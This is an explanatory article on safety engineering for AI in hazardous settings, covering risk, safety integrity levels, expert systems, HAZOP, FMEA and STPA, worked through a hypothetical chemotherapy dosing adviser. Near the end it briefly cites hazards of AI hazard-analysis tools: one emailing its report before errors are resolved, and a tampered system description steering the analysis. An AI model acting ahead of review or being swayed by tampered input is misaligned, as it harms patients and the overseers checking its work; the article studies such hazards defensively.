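# Safety engineering for AI in hazardous applications, and what expert systems taught about it

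## Hazards, safety functions and expert systems

Safety engineering deals with systems that can injure or kill people, such as nuclear reactors, chemical plants, aircraft, cars and radiotherapy machines. Safety engineers work out how a system could do harm, then change its design until the harm is rare enough, or mild enough, for society to accept. Since the 1970s they have also had to judge artificial intelligence (AI) in such systems. The AI programs of the 1970s to 1990s were mostly expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules written by human specialists. Most of the AI that companies install today consists of trained models, whose behaviour comes from data. These include the large language models behind chatbots. Engineers judge both kinds of AI using terms from ordinary safety practice that apply to any machine.

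### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm means injury to people or damage to their health, and many definitions add damage to property and the environment. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions, such as a reactor core without cooling. Nobody is hurt at the moment the water stops flowing, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel even after the nuclear reaction has stopped, and the fuel can melt unless something restores the cooling. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is, so a very rare meltdown and a fairly common car crash can both be serious risks.

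No system has zero risk. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts for that use. This level is different for an aircraft carrying airline passengers and the same aircraft on a military mission. The level can be very low. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew once a day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

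### Safety functions and how reliable they must be

A safety function is an action that brings a process to a safe state or keeps it there. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes the protection systems that perform these actions from ordinary control systems. A control system continuously adjusts pumps and valves to keep the process within its normal limits. A protection system intervenes only when readings go beyond the safe limits, for example by shutting the process down. If a safety function is needed no more than once a year, engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed.

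Suppose a reactor's main cooling pump fails once every ten years, and each time an automatic shutdown has to stop the nuclear reaction. The plant's owner and the regulator agree that a pump failure without a shutdown may happen at most once in 20,000 years. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the required probability of failure on demand as *h* / *d*, where *h* is the tolerable rate of the hazard and *d* is the rate of demands on the safety function. Here *h* is 1/20,000 per year and *d* is 1/10 per year, which gives 0.0005, or at most one failure in 2,000 demands.

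IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The example falls in SIL 3.

| Band | Probability of failure on demand | One failure in | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 demands | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 demands | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
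| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The National Academies suggest traffic lights as a typical SIL 1 application and an airliner's electronic flight controls as SIL 4. People are unreliable by this standard. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten, and accepts a figure of one in a hundred only where the owner has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. If the shutdown in the example depended on somebody pressing a button, the pump would typically fail without a shutdown once in a hundred years.

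The failure rates also cover only random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out, as the software company itemis points out in its explanation of the bands. They cannot meaningfully describe a mistake in the specification or the software, which is present from the first day and causes trouble whenever the right conditions occur. IEC 61508 therefore attaches rules about the development process to each band. Most of what can go wrong with an AI component is of the second kind, so the failure rates leave a large gap for AI.

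### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

A system can be unsafe even when all its parts work. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2016), in *Engineering a Safer World*, gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Unfolding the spacecraft's legs during the descent produced stray signals. The software engineers had learned that such signals meant touchdown, so their program shut off the descent engines, and the lander crashed. The legs behaved normally and the software met its specification, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

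An unreliable system can still be safe. An automatic shutdown that stops a reactor five times a year for no reason is unreliable, but each of these errors leaves the reactor in a safe state. Engineers call a design fail-safe when its failures lead to a safe state.

Because of this distinction, an AI system's high accuracy score can be misleading. A leak detector that never reports a leak is still right on almost every day of a plant's life.

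### How an expert system reaches its advice

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Leveson counts this among the accidents that happened because operators followed their training.

After the accident, the industry paid more attention to the demands a control room places on its operators. Nelson (1982), in *REACTOR*, compared a reactor crew to a doctor, because normal operation takes little care but an emergency requires a quick and correct diagnosis. *REACTOR* was also the name of the expert system that Nelson's company was developing to help with that diagnosis. The abstract of *Expert systems and their use in nuclear power plants* gives the usual reasons for wanting such help, which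 are the number of readings and the effects of fatigue and stress on the people interpreting them. A program could also stand in for a specialist who was off duty. A test reactor in Hanford, Washington, needed diagnoses of damaged fuel at any hour, so engineers there built a system called CRAW, for "Clone of Rawlins", after the resident expert.

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules and facts, and a separate program, the inference engine, applies them to the case at hand. Three invented rules about a leaking coolant pipe are enough to show how it works:

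- **Rule 1.** If the pressure in the cooling circuit is falling and the water level in the circuit's pressure tank is falling, then the circuit is losing coolant.
- **Rule 2.** If the circuit is losing coolant and radiation inside the reactor building is above normal, then there is a leak inside the building.
- **Rule 3.** If there is a leak inside the building and the emergency cooling pumps are not running, then advise the operator to start the pumps.

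Suppose that over ten minutes the pressure drops from 155 to 129 bar and the tank level from 55 to 31 percent. Radiation in the building is five times its normal level, and the flow meter on the emergency pumps reads zero. The program first turns these numbers into facts by comparing them with fixed thresholds: pressure falling, level falling, radiation high, pumps off. The inference engine then looks for a rule whose conditions are all on the list of facts. Only Rule 1 qualifies, so the engine adds "the circuit is losing coolant" to the list. Rule 2 now matches and adds "the leak is inside the building." Rule 3 then matches, and the screen shows the advice to start the pumps. If the operator asks why, the program can print the rules it used and the readings behind them. Some expert systems search in the other direction, from a suspected diagnosis back to the facts that would support it,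 as the medical program MYCIN did in the 1970s.

Real systems had more rules but worked in much the same way. *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Uhrig, 1989) describes one under test at the Kuosheng plant in Taiwan that held the emergency operating procedures as about 250 rules. It took readings directly from the plant, checked all the rules in less than a second, and explained its conclusions to the operators.

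The three rules also show the method's weaknesses. At Three Mile Island, water escaped through a valve at the top of the pressure tank, and the level in the tank rose while the pressure fell. Rule 1 would not have matched, so neither would the other two, and the operator would have seen no advice. A broken radiation sensor would have the same effect by preventing Rule 2 from matching. An expert system covers the situations its developers thought of, provided the sensors work.

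### What changes when the behaviour comes from data

A trained model for the same job contains no such rules. Its developers instead collect thousands of examples, each pairing a set of sensor readings with the correct answer, such as "normal", "leak inside the building" or "pump failure". The model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters, of which a large model has billions. A training program runs the model on the examples, measures its errors with a formula called a loss function, changes the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. Given the readings from the leaking pipe, the trained model might output a score of 0.93 for "leak inside the building". It learned from the examples that falling pressure matters, but nobody can point to the parameters that hold this knowledge.

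Training can automate tasks that no specialist could put into rules, such as recognising a crack in a scan of a steel pipe, but the developers lose a clear statement of what the system covers. According to the National Academies, even a model with no errors on its training examples can make errors on new ones. They add that it cannot be trusted on inputs unlike those examples, and that such inputs are hard to detect with current methods. For a model trained on leaks from broken pipes, a leak through the top of the pressure tank might be such an input. The expert system would have left the screen blank, whereas a simple classifier would have picked one of its labels, perhaps with a high score.

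An engineer who finds the gap in Rule 1 can write a fourth rule and check it against the other three, although in a base of hundreds of rules a new one may well clash with an old one. To repair the trained model, developers need new examples and another round of training, which can change its behaviour in cases it used to get right. Examples of accidents are scarce, and the IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) reports that nuclear datasets in general tend to be small.

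Developers first train large language models to predict the next word in very large collections of text, then adapt them to particular tasks. Few plants could afford to train a model from scratch, so they rely on one that somebody else has trained. According to the IAEA, this gives them less insight into the training data and makes the model's behaviour harder to predict.

### Adviser, controller or protection

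How much harm an AI's error can do depends heavily on whether the AI advises an operator, controls the process, or forms part of the plant's protection system. The reactor with the failing pump illustrates the difference.

When an AI advises an operator, bad advice does harm only if the operator follows it and the protection then fails or does not cover the situation. When an AI controls the pumps and valves itself, its errors place extra demands on the protection. Suppose a new AI controller causes a failure that requires a shutdown once a year, while the old equipment did so once in ten years. If the shutdown system is unchanged and fails on one demand in 2,000, a failure without a shutdown is now expected once in 2,000 years instead of once in 20,000. HSE therefore asks designers to count control failures. For a control system with no safety rating, it does not accept a claim of fewer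 than one failure per 100,000 hours, or about eleven years.

When an AI is part of the protection, its error rate replaces the one in 2,000. If a model decides when to shut down and misses one real emergency in twenty, the plant goes unprotected once in 200 years. The National Academies call an error rate of one in twenty excellent on ImageNet, a well-known test of recognising objects in photographs, but contrast it with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that critical systems can require. The comparison is rough, because the first rate is per photograph and the second, in the SIL table, is per hour, and because a handful of pressure sensors may be much easier to interpret than a photograph. Still, the National Academies consider the gap so large that it is essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone, and some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning.

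If a plant relies on the operator to perform a safety function, HSE treats the operator as part of the safety system, and any supporting software also has to meet the required integrity level. An AI that tells the operator when to press the shutdown button is therefore part of the protection, even if it is called an adviser.

An AI system's level of autonomy does not by itself determine how dangerous it is. The IAEA uses a scale from the US nuclear regulator in which people decide with AI help at levels 1 and 2, the machine decides under human supervision at level 3, and no human intervenes at level 4. A level 4 system that reorders spare parts can still do far less damage than a level 1 system that gives advice while a reactor is losing coolant.

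### Where AI works now

In nuclear plants, AI mostly helps staff find and use documents. Pacific Gas and Electric installed a language-model tool to help workers at its Diablo Canyon plant in California search technical documents (The Markup, *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used at a nuclear power plant*, 2025). In August 2026 the tool's supplier, Atomic Canyon, launched NIVA, an assistant for the whole US fleet that uses regulatory guides and technical reports to answer questions and finds records of earlier operating experience (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, 2026). Nearly all of the 94 US reactors were offered AI this year, and most accepted (IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot, *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI*, 2026). Atomic Canyon's head, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make decisions about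 running a plant even in the long term (IT之家, *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI*, 2026, a Chinese article on the IEEE Spectrum report).

Some uses involve the reactor more directly. The IAEA describes a model that predicts how much moisture the steam carries out of a boiling water reactor. Engineers already use it to plan fuel reloads, but the IAEA says most proposed applications are still pilots. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that an international group under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has so far worked through a mock safety case for real-time monitoring. Uhrig found much the same division in 1989, when most expert systems in operation worked outside the control room and the American ones he described only gave advice.

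The evidence for chemical plants is thinner. The National Academies list chemical process control among the fields where engineers are exploring machine learning, which falls short of routine use. They also report that hospitals use deep learning (training with many-layered neural networks) on medical images such as X-rays and CT and MRI scans. The model's role is advisory as long as a clinician makes the diagnosis.

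Cars have gone furthest in handing over control. The industry's scale of driving automation runs from level 0 to level 5, and the National Academies place most cars on the road between levels 0 and 3. At level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver has to stay engaged and ready to take over. At level 3 the driver may disengage until the car signals them to take over, and at level 4 the car needs no human intervention within a defined area or set of conditions. A trained model that drives at level 4 is a controller with no operator as a backup, and if the same model also decides when to make an emergency stop, it is also part of the protection system.

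## Finding out how an AI system could cause harm

A self-driving car's emergency stop and a reactor's automatic shutdown protect people only in situations that their designers foresaw. Hazard analysis is an organised search for dangerous situations before a system goes into use. Engineers and people who know the process describe how the system works, search that description for hazards and their causes, and then change the design. In *Safeware*, Wears and Leveson recommend trying remedies in a fixed order: eliminate the hazard, or else prevent it, control it when it occurs, and limit the damage. For an insulin or painkiller pump, the designers would first look for a less dangerous drug. If there were none, they would make an overdose hard to deliver, add a way to detect and counteract one, and prepare emergency treatment.

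Testing cannot replace this search. Wears and Leveson point out that testers can try only a small part of a program's possible states, and that the tests will almost certainly leave out whatever the designers forgot.

Chemotherapy is a good example because there is only a narrow gap between a dose that works against the tumour and one that threatens the patient's life (Hammond, Harris and colleagues, *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support*, 1994). The drugs suppress the bone marrow, which makes blood cells. The patient can then die of an infection from having too few white cells, or of bleeding from having too few platelets.

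Suppose a hospital plans to install an AI that recommends the drug dose for each round of cancer treatment. It reads the patient's weight, blood tests and past treatment from the hospital record. An oncologist approves or changes the recommendation, a pharmacist prepares the drugs, and a nurse gives them.

### Guide words, fault trees and failure modes

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, starts from the flows in a system. In a chemical plant these are liquids and gases in pipes, but a flow can also be data. The team takes each flow in turn and applies a list of guide words to it. For the blood counts that travel from the laboratory to the dosing AI, the discussion might go like this:

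- **No.** No result arrives. Does the AI stop, or does it use the previous one?
- **More.** The count reads higher than it really is, so the AI recommends a full dose for a patient whose bone marrow is failing.
- **Late.** The result arrives after the AI has made its recommendation.
- **Other than.** The result belongs to another patient.

For each deviation, the team writes down causes, consequences and existing safeguards. In *A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) used a variant of HAZOP to predict why patients recovering from chest surgery might be given their heart drugs incorrectly. They then applied machine learning to hospital records to find where the actual causes differed from the predicted ones.

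A fault tree starts from a harm, such as "the patient receives an overdose", and works backwards. The harm goes at the top, and the events that would have to happen first go below it, joined by "and" or "or". Suppose the AI recommends an overdose once in 1,000 times, and the oncologist and the pharmacist each miss one in ten, the figure HSE assumes for an operator. All three have to fail for the patient to receive an overdose, so the expected rate is 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one overdose in 100,000 recommendations.

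The multiplication is valid only if the three failures are independent. If someone types the wrong weight into the record, the AI, the oncologist and the pharmacist all work from the same wrong number, and the dose looks correct to each of them. If that happens in one record in 10,000, this error causes ten times as many overdoses as the tree predicted. The analysts can add the error to the tree as another branch, but only if they think of it.

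In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military first described in 1949, a team lists the ways each part of a system or step of a procedure can fail. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Radiation Planning Assistant, an AI system that outlines organs on scans and plans radiotherapy. A user might skip the manual quality check, believing the software has already done it. This failure scored 8 for severity, 5 for frequency and 9 for difficulty of detection, which gives a risk priority number of 360, above the high-risk threshold of 125.

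Multiplying the scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection can give a misleading ranking. A fatal error that is rare and easy to spot might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, less than a nuisance scored 3 × 7 × 3 = 63. Many hospitals therefore also give priority to any failure above a certain severity, as shown by the tables in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025). Of the 62 studies in that review, 75 percent used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).

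All three methods work best when analysts can say what each part is for and what its failure would look like, which is harder with a trained model. *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026) describes a version of FMEA for machine learning, developed because traditional techniques often work poorly on components whose behaviour depends on data.

### Looking for unsafe control

The Mars Polar Lander crashed although its legs and software did what their designers intended. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to anticipate such accidents. Analysts using STPA look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, whether or not anything has broken. In *Safety-III*, Leveson attributes accidents to inadequate control over hazards and rejects the search for a single root cause.

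In STPA, a controller is anyone or anything that gives commands, such as a doctor, a program or a hospital's management. Its commands are called control actions, and the information it receives about their effects is called feedback. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, lists what a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. Many accidents happen when this model no longer matches reality. For example, an oncologist who wrongly believes that a patient's kidneys are healthy may prescribe a dose meant for healthy kidneys.

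*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method's four steps, which are easy to follow when applied to the dosing AI. The hospital, causes and time limits below are invented.

**Step 1: losses and hazards.** The hospital wants to avoid two losses: a patient dies or is seriously injured by the treatment, or a patient's cancer grows because the treatment was too weak. The matching hazards are that a patient receives more of a drug than their body can tolerate, or less than the tumour requires. Reversing each hazard gives a first constraint, such as "no patient may receive more of a drug than they can tolerate".

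In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. The AI sends a recommended dose to the oncologist, who sends a prescription to the pharmacist, who sends the prepared drugs to the nurse. The hospital record carries blood test results, weight and side effects back to the oncologist and the AI.

Step 3 is to identify **unsafe control actions**. For every arrow in the drawing, the analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give the command, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, continue it for too long, or stop it too soon.

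**Step 4: causes and constraints.** For each unsafe action, they work out what could cause it and what would prevent it. The table shows one example of each type for a single command, the AI's dose recommendation.

| Type | Unsafe action | Possible cause | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The AI recommends no change after the patient's kidneys have weakened, so last month's dose stands | Another ward ordered the kidney test, and the AI receives only the cancer clinic's results | The pharmacy must never repeat an old dose without a new prescription |
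| Given when unsafe | The AI recommends the standard dose for a patient whose liver cannot break the drug down | The training data contained almost no such patients | For groups of patients outside the test data, the oncologist must calculate the dose without the AI |
| Wrong time or order | The AI recommends the next round before the white blood cells have recovered | Today's blood count is still in the laboratory, so the AI uses last week's | Separate software must block any recommendation based on a count more than 24 hours old |
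| Too long or too short | The AI keeps recommending adriamycin after the patient's lifetime total has reached a level that weakens the heart | The patient had earlier treatment at another hospital | The oncologist must enter the lifetime total first, and the software must stop at the limit |

The AI doesn't crash in any of these cases, and the laboratory doesn't make a mistake. A careful FMEA might have identified the late blood count, since data transfer is a step in the procedure. It would be less likely to identify the repeated dose, because every step in that case works as intended.

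The analysts then do the same for the oncologist, who might approve a recommendation after a glance because the last 200 were right. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to this part of the loop, for an AI that helps doctors diagnose disease. The hazards it lists include relying too heavily on the AI, rejecting it out of distrust, and misunderstanding its output. One resulting constraint is that the clinician must not rely too heavily on the system. A hospital cannot enforce that as it stands, so the paper translates the constraints into rules for screen design.

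Hospital policy can also change who controls whom. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analyses a program under development in the Netherlands that warns doctors of blood poisoning in premature babies. The doctor is supposed to make the final decision, but if the hospital requires doctors to use the program, the program in effect controls the doctor, and the analysts have to redraw the diagram.

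STPA produces a long list of unsafe actions but no probabilities or scores, so analysts need some other way to decide which to deal with first.

### The cancer-treatment adviser of the 1990s

Hammond and colleagues carried out their review for OaSiS, a prototype decision-support program from the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London. OaSiS helped oncologists follow protocols, the detailed treatment plans for clinical trials. A clinic might use as many as 40 protocols, each 30 to 50 pages long. The team analysed many of them and discussed them with clinical and pharmacy staff, then turned the hazards they found into general rules with blanks to fill in.

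One such rule forbids an action during a necessary treatment if it worsens a dangerous side effect of that treatment and a harmless alternative exists. For example, cisplatin can damage the kidneys, so doctors should avoid antibiotics that also damage them, such as gentamicin, during and just after treatment. Another rule covers drugs that weaken each other. For example, aspirin reduces the effect of one form of interferon, but indomethacin does not. A third produces warnings about how to give a drug, such as that piroxantrone must be infused slowly because it can cause seizures. Other rules cover protective treatments, such as giving folinic acid to limit methotrexate's damage to the bone marrow.

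OaSiS let the oncologist change its recommendations and used the rules about harmful combinations to check those changes. The first version could not represent the order and timing of actions. This was a serious gap because timing often makes a cancer treatment dangerous. For example, doctors give taxol before cisplatin because the reverse order can cause a severe shortage of white blood cells. The team was experimenting with a richer logic to address this. Das, a team member, and John Fox later worked on programs that manage hazards while running.

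The review dealt much better with the treatment than with the program that gives the advice. Its rules concern drugs and patients, so a hospital could use them today to check doses from a language model. None of the published examples deals with an oncologist who trusts the program too much, or with a blood count that arrives late. Hammond and colleagues give no figures on how many hazards they found or missed, and OaSiS had not yet been trialled in a clinic.

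### Harm when nothing is broken

Wears and Leveson describe a Friday night in a large hospital when nurses received drugs that nobody had ordered for their patients. The drugs matched the pharmacy computer's records, which were wrong. Earlier that day, staff had repaired a database fault by reloading part of the data from a backup tape. The reload was incomplete, but nothing on the screen showed this. The pharmacy recalled every drug cart and rebuilt the deliveries from the previous day's printouts and handwritten orders, and as far as anyone knows no patient came to serious harm. The software had performed as designed, but its designers had not anticipated this situation.

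It is often unclear what it means for an AI system to work "as designed". Ordinary software has a specification that states what it should do, and engineers check its behaviour against it. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, point out that AI systems often have only an implicit specification. In an expert system it is contained in the rules and facts, and in a trained model it follows from the choice of training data and loss function. The training data are finite, but the world can produce an unlimited number of situations, so a model can do exactly what its training led it to do and still cause harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) treats this point as critical for AI in general.

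The car industry addresses this problem in ISO 21448, a standard published in 2022 on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise without any malfunction. These can come from an incomplete specification, the limits of the sensors or the model, or misuse that the designers should have foreseen. Engineers classify driving situations as safe or hazardous, and as known or unknown. They redesign the car to handle the known hazardous situations, or restrict where it may drive. They also search for unknown hazardous situations through analysis, simulation and test drives, until they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

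A crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016 shows the kind of problems the standard addresses, which a search for broken parts would not find. A Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck that was crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. According to the investigators, whom Dobbe quotes, the car's control system was not designed to identify a crossing truck and could not do so. The design also allowed the driver to stop paying attention for long periods.

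The weakness of this approach is that nobody can count the unknown situations. A long series of test drives without surprises is some evidence that few unknown situations remain on those roads, but little evidence about a new city. Similarly, tests of a dosing AI provide little evidence about how it will perform once patients start taking a drug released after its training.

### Why changing the model is not enough

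Dobbe argues that no change to the model alone can make an AI system safe. Developers often respond to a dangerous output by retraining the model, which makes bad outputs less likely but cannot rule them out. Whether a bad output injures somebody depends on what people, other machines and organisations do with it. The designers therefore also have to set constraints on those other parts of the system and make somebody responsible for enforcing each one.

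His example is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Developers can remove a measurable bias from the model, but if officers still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, those arrests become the next training data and the bias returns. He also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Much of the press coverage focused on the test driver, who had been looking at her phone. Investigators named her failure as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of the drivers, and its lack of measures against inattention.

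Dobbe takes seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work. Neither high reliability nor fewer software errors makes a system safe. Chains of events explain accidents poorly, and probabilities are often a poor way to describe safety. Operators' mistakes largely result from their work environment. Systems drift towards higher risk over time, especially under pressure to cut costs. Assigning blame makes it harder to find out what happened.

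The table for the dosing AI partly supports Dobbe's argument. More training data would help with only one of the four causes, the patients with the liver problem. The other three lie in the hospital's data links and records. A model that requested missing treatment history could help with the fourth, but somebody would still have to find it. Better models remove some causes of harm and are still worth pursuing, but Dobbe's argument is a reason to put the most important limits outside the model, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) also recommends. Dobbe admits that the flexibility of AI makes such limits hard to write, and suggests that trying to write them may show that AI is the wrong tool for the job.

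### What analyses of AI systems have found and missed

Some of the best evidence comes from radiotherapy, where hospitals already use AI to plan treatment. In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff take a new scan at the start of a session, and highly automated software helps them outline the organs and draws up a new plan while the patient waits. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) reports an STPA of such a system at Massachusetts General Hospital. The team met for an hour a month for a year and did several hours' work between meetings. They found 119 control actions and 496 ways these could be unsafe. Existing checks would probably catch 257 of those, and the other 239 called for new measures.

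The most common causes were distraction or forgetting (20 percent), rushing (17 percent) and poor training (16 percent). Most of the unsafe actions arose in interactions between the staff and the software, and few came from software failures. This is partly because the team treated only the staff as controllers. They might have found more problems in the planning software if they had treated it as a controller too. The hospital introduced its new safety measures while treatments were under way, so the team could not measure whether errors became rarer.

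Staff at a German hospital listed 122 failure modes before they began adaptive treatment in 2022. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* describes how they checked the list against their experience after a year and 400 treatment sessions. According to Foote and colleagues' summary, some of the original worries turned out not to apply, and several failures had occurred that nobody had predicted.

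Nair and colleagues used language models to look for failure modes that experts had missed. Experts had already analysed the Radiation Planning Assistant twice and listed 68 failure modes for one type of treatment and 290 for the wider process. Physicists and software developers then asked four language models for more. The models produced 190 suggestions. The team discarded 44 as vague or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new ones.

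Only three of the 79 were high-risk, and all three involved unclear responsibility, such as a clinic where nobody is assigned to check the AI's outlines. Clinicians at two South African centres found several of the top risks plausible but had not met most of them in practice. The models' risk scores were a poor guide to importance, averaging 110 against the experts' 36. The models were still useful for extending a list that people then sort.

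A language model that helps with hazard analysis can itself create hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools. The hazards it reports include a tool that emails its report before errors are resolved, and a tampered system description that influences the whole analysis.

### Can anyone list the hazards of a general-purpose model?

If experts miss hazards in a system with one purpose, a complete list of hazards for a general-purpose language model looks hopeless. The same model can recommend a dose, write software and answer questions about any drug, and its supplier cannot foresee every use. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, add that different analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams of the same AI system and find different hazards. They call their results exploratory and note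 that general-purpose AI has no established risk-management standard yet. Dobbe considers large language models unsafe by design because nobody has managed to set reasonable safety requirements for them.

Analysts also disagree when they assess systems without AI. Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed failure mode and effects analyses (FMEAs) of radiosurgery, a precise form of radiotherapy, and found that they listed from 99 to 409 failure modes. Some of this variation comes from differences in equipment and level of detail. Hospitals use the lists anyway, because a partial list still shows them where to add checks.

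Rismani and colleagues avoid part of the problem by analysing one use at a time. For a program that generates images from text, they found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary, so they analysed how an artist produces and publishes one particular output. Similarly, even if the hospital's dosing adviser contains a language model, the hospital can analyse its use for dosing and leave out the model's unrelated abilities, such as writing poetry.

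It also helps to identify the possible harms first. A language model can arrive at a wrong dose in countless ways, but the hospital has to avoid only a few outcomes: too much of a drug, too little, the wrong drug, the wrong time or the wrong route into the body. A limit on the dose works regardless of how the model arrived at its number.

Mylius argues more modestly that STPA can reveal causes of harm that workshops and discussions with experts may miss, and that it leaves a record others can check. The companies that build the most advanced models describe such workshops and discussions, but no systematic method for finding hazards. He demonstrates STPA on one scenario but does not compare teams that used different methods. As evidence that STPA doesn't take too much effort, he cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects whose repair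 would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

These replies are convincing for an adviser with a fixed task and a narrow output. They are much weaker for an AI agent that can send messages, run commands and use other software, because analysts cannot list all its control actions, as step 3 requires. The designers must either restrict the agent to actions they can list or accept that the analysis covers only part of what it might do.

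Updates cause a further problem for both kinds of system. Rismani and colleagues found a type of cause that conventional STPA does not usually consider, in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what the AI can do and the existing safeguards no longer fit. If the hospital's supplier replaces the language model inside the dosing adviser, the staff have to go through the unsafe actions and their causes again, even if the control diagram looks the same.

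## Testing and verifying the AI component

Once a hospital knows which errors by its dosing AI would be dangerous, it needs evidence of how often the AI makes them. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) distinguishes verification, which checks whether developers built the system correctly, from validation, which checks whether they chose the right system to build. Engineers can verify much of an expert system before testing it, because they can read its rules. For a trained model, they depend mostly on tests, which can support only fairly modest claims.

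### Checking the rules of an expert system

The three rules about a leaking coolant pipe form a chain. Under Rule 1, falling pressure and a falling tank level indicate a loss of coolant. Under Rule 2, a loss of coolant and high radiation indicate a leak inside the building. Rule 3 then produces the advice to start the emergency pumps. If other engineers add rules over the years, a checking program can find suspicious patterns among the rules even if it contains no information about reactors.

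| Problem | Added rule | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | If the pressure and the tank level are falling, then the circuit is intact | Rule 1 draws the opposite conclusion from the same readings |
| Redundant | If the pressure and the tank level are falling and radiation is high, then there is a leak inside the building | Rules 1 and 2 already lead to this conclusion |
| Subsumed | If the circuit is losing coolant, radiation is high and the building is getting warmer, then there is a leak inside the building | Rule 2 reaches the same conclusion with fewer conditions |
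| Circular | If there is a leak inside the building, then the circuit is losing coolant | Rule 2 runs the other way, so a program that searches backwards from a suspected leak can go round forever |
| Missing | If there is a leak outside the building, then advise the operator to close the isolation valves | No rule or sensor ever establishes a leak outside the building, so the advice never appears |

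O'Keefe and O'Leary call such patterns anomalies rather than errors, because some are deliberate. A developer may want one detailed rule that reaches a conclusion with high confidence and a simpler one for when a reading is missing. Redundant rules mostly waste time, but if an engineer corrects one copy and forgets the other, the two contradict each other.

Contradictions are harder to find when they involve several rules. Suppose somebody adds the rule "if the pressure and the tank level are falling and radiation is high, then advise the operator to leave the emergency pumps off". None of the original rules has this set of conditions, but together those rules lead to the opposite advice. Early tools often compared rules in pairs and could miss such contradictions. A later tool, KB-Reducer, worked out every combination of readings that leads to each conclusion and checked for conflicts. It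 took 40 seconds of computing time for 30 rules and 10 hours for 370, or 900 times as long for about 12 times as many rules.

The checking program also has to know which conclusions exclude each other. Engineers could list these conflicts in EVA, a tool from the aerospace company Lockheed, but the list could grow larger than the knowledge base.

Gaps in the rules cause the most trouble. Pressure can be falling or not, and so can the tank level, which makes four combinations. Rule 1 covers one of them. A program can easily list the other three, but an engineer has to notice that one of them, falling pressure with a level that is not falling, needs a rule. That was the pattern at Three Mile Island. With 30 such yes-or-no facts, there are over a billion combinations. O'Keefe and O'Leary say that these checks can reveal some places where knowledge is probably missing but cannot show that the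 knowledge is complete.

Some expert systems also attach weights to their rules. In one common scheme, *S* is the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true, divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. *N* is the same ratio for the absence of the evidence. If radiation is high in 90 percent of leaks inside the building and in 1 percent of other situations, then *S* is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, and *N* is 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.1. Whenever *S* is above 1, *N* must be below 1, so a rule with both weights above 1 contains a mistake. O'Leary applied such checks to a number of published expert systems and found that almost all used the scheme wrongly or had odd weights.

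### Sources and experts
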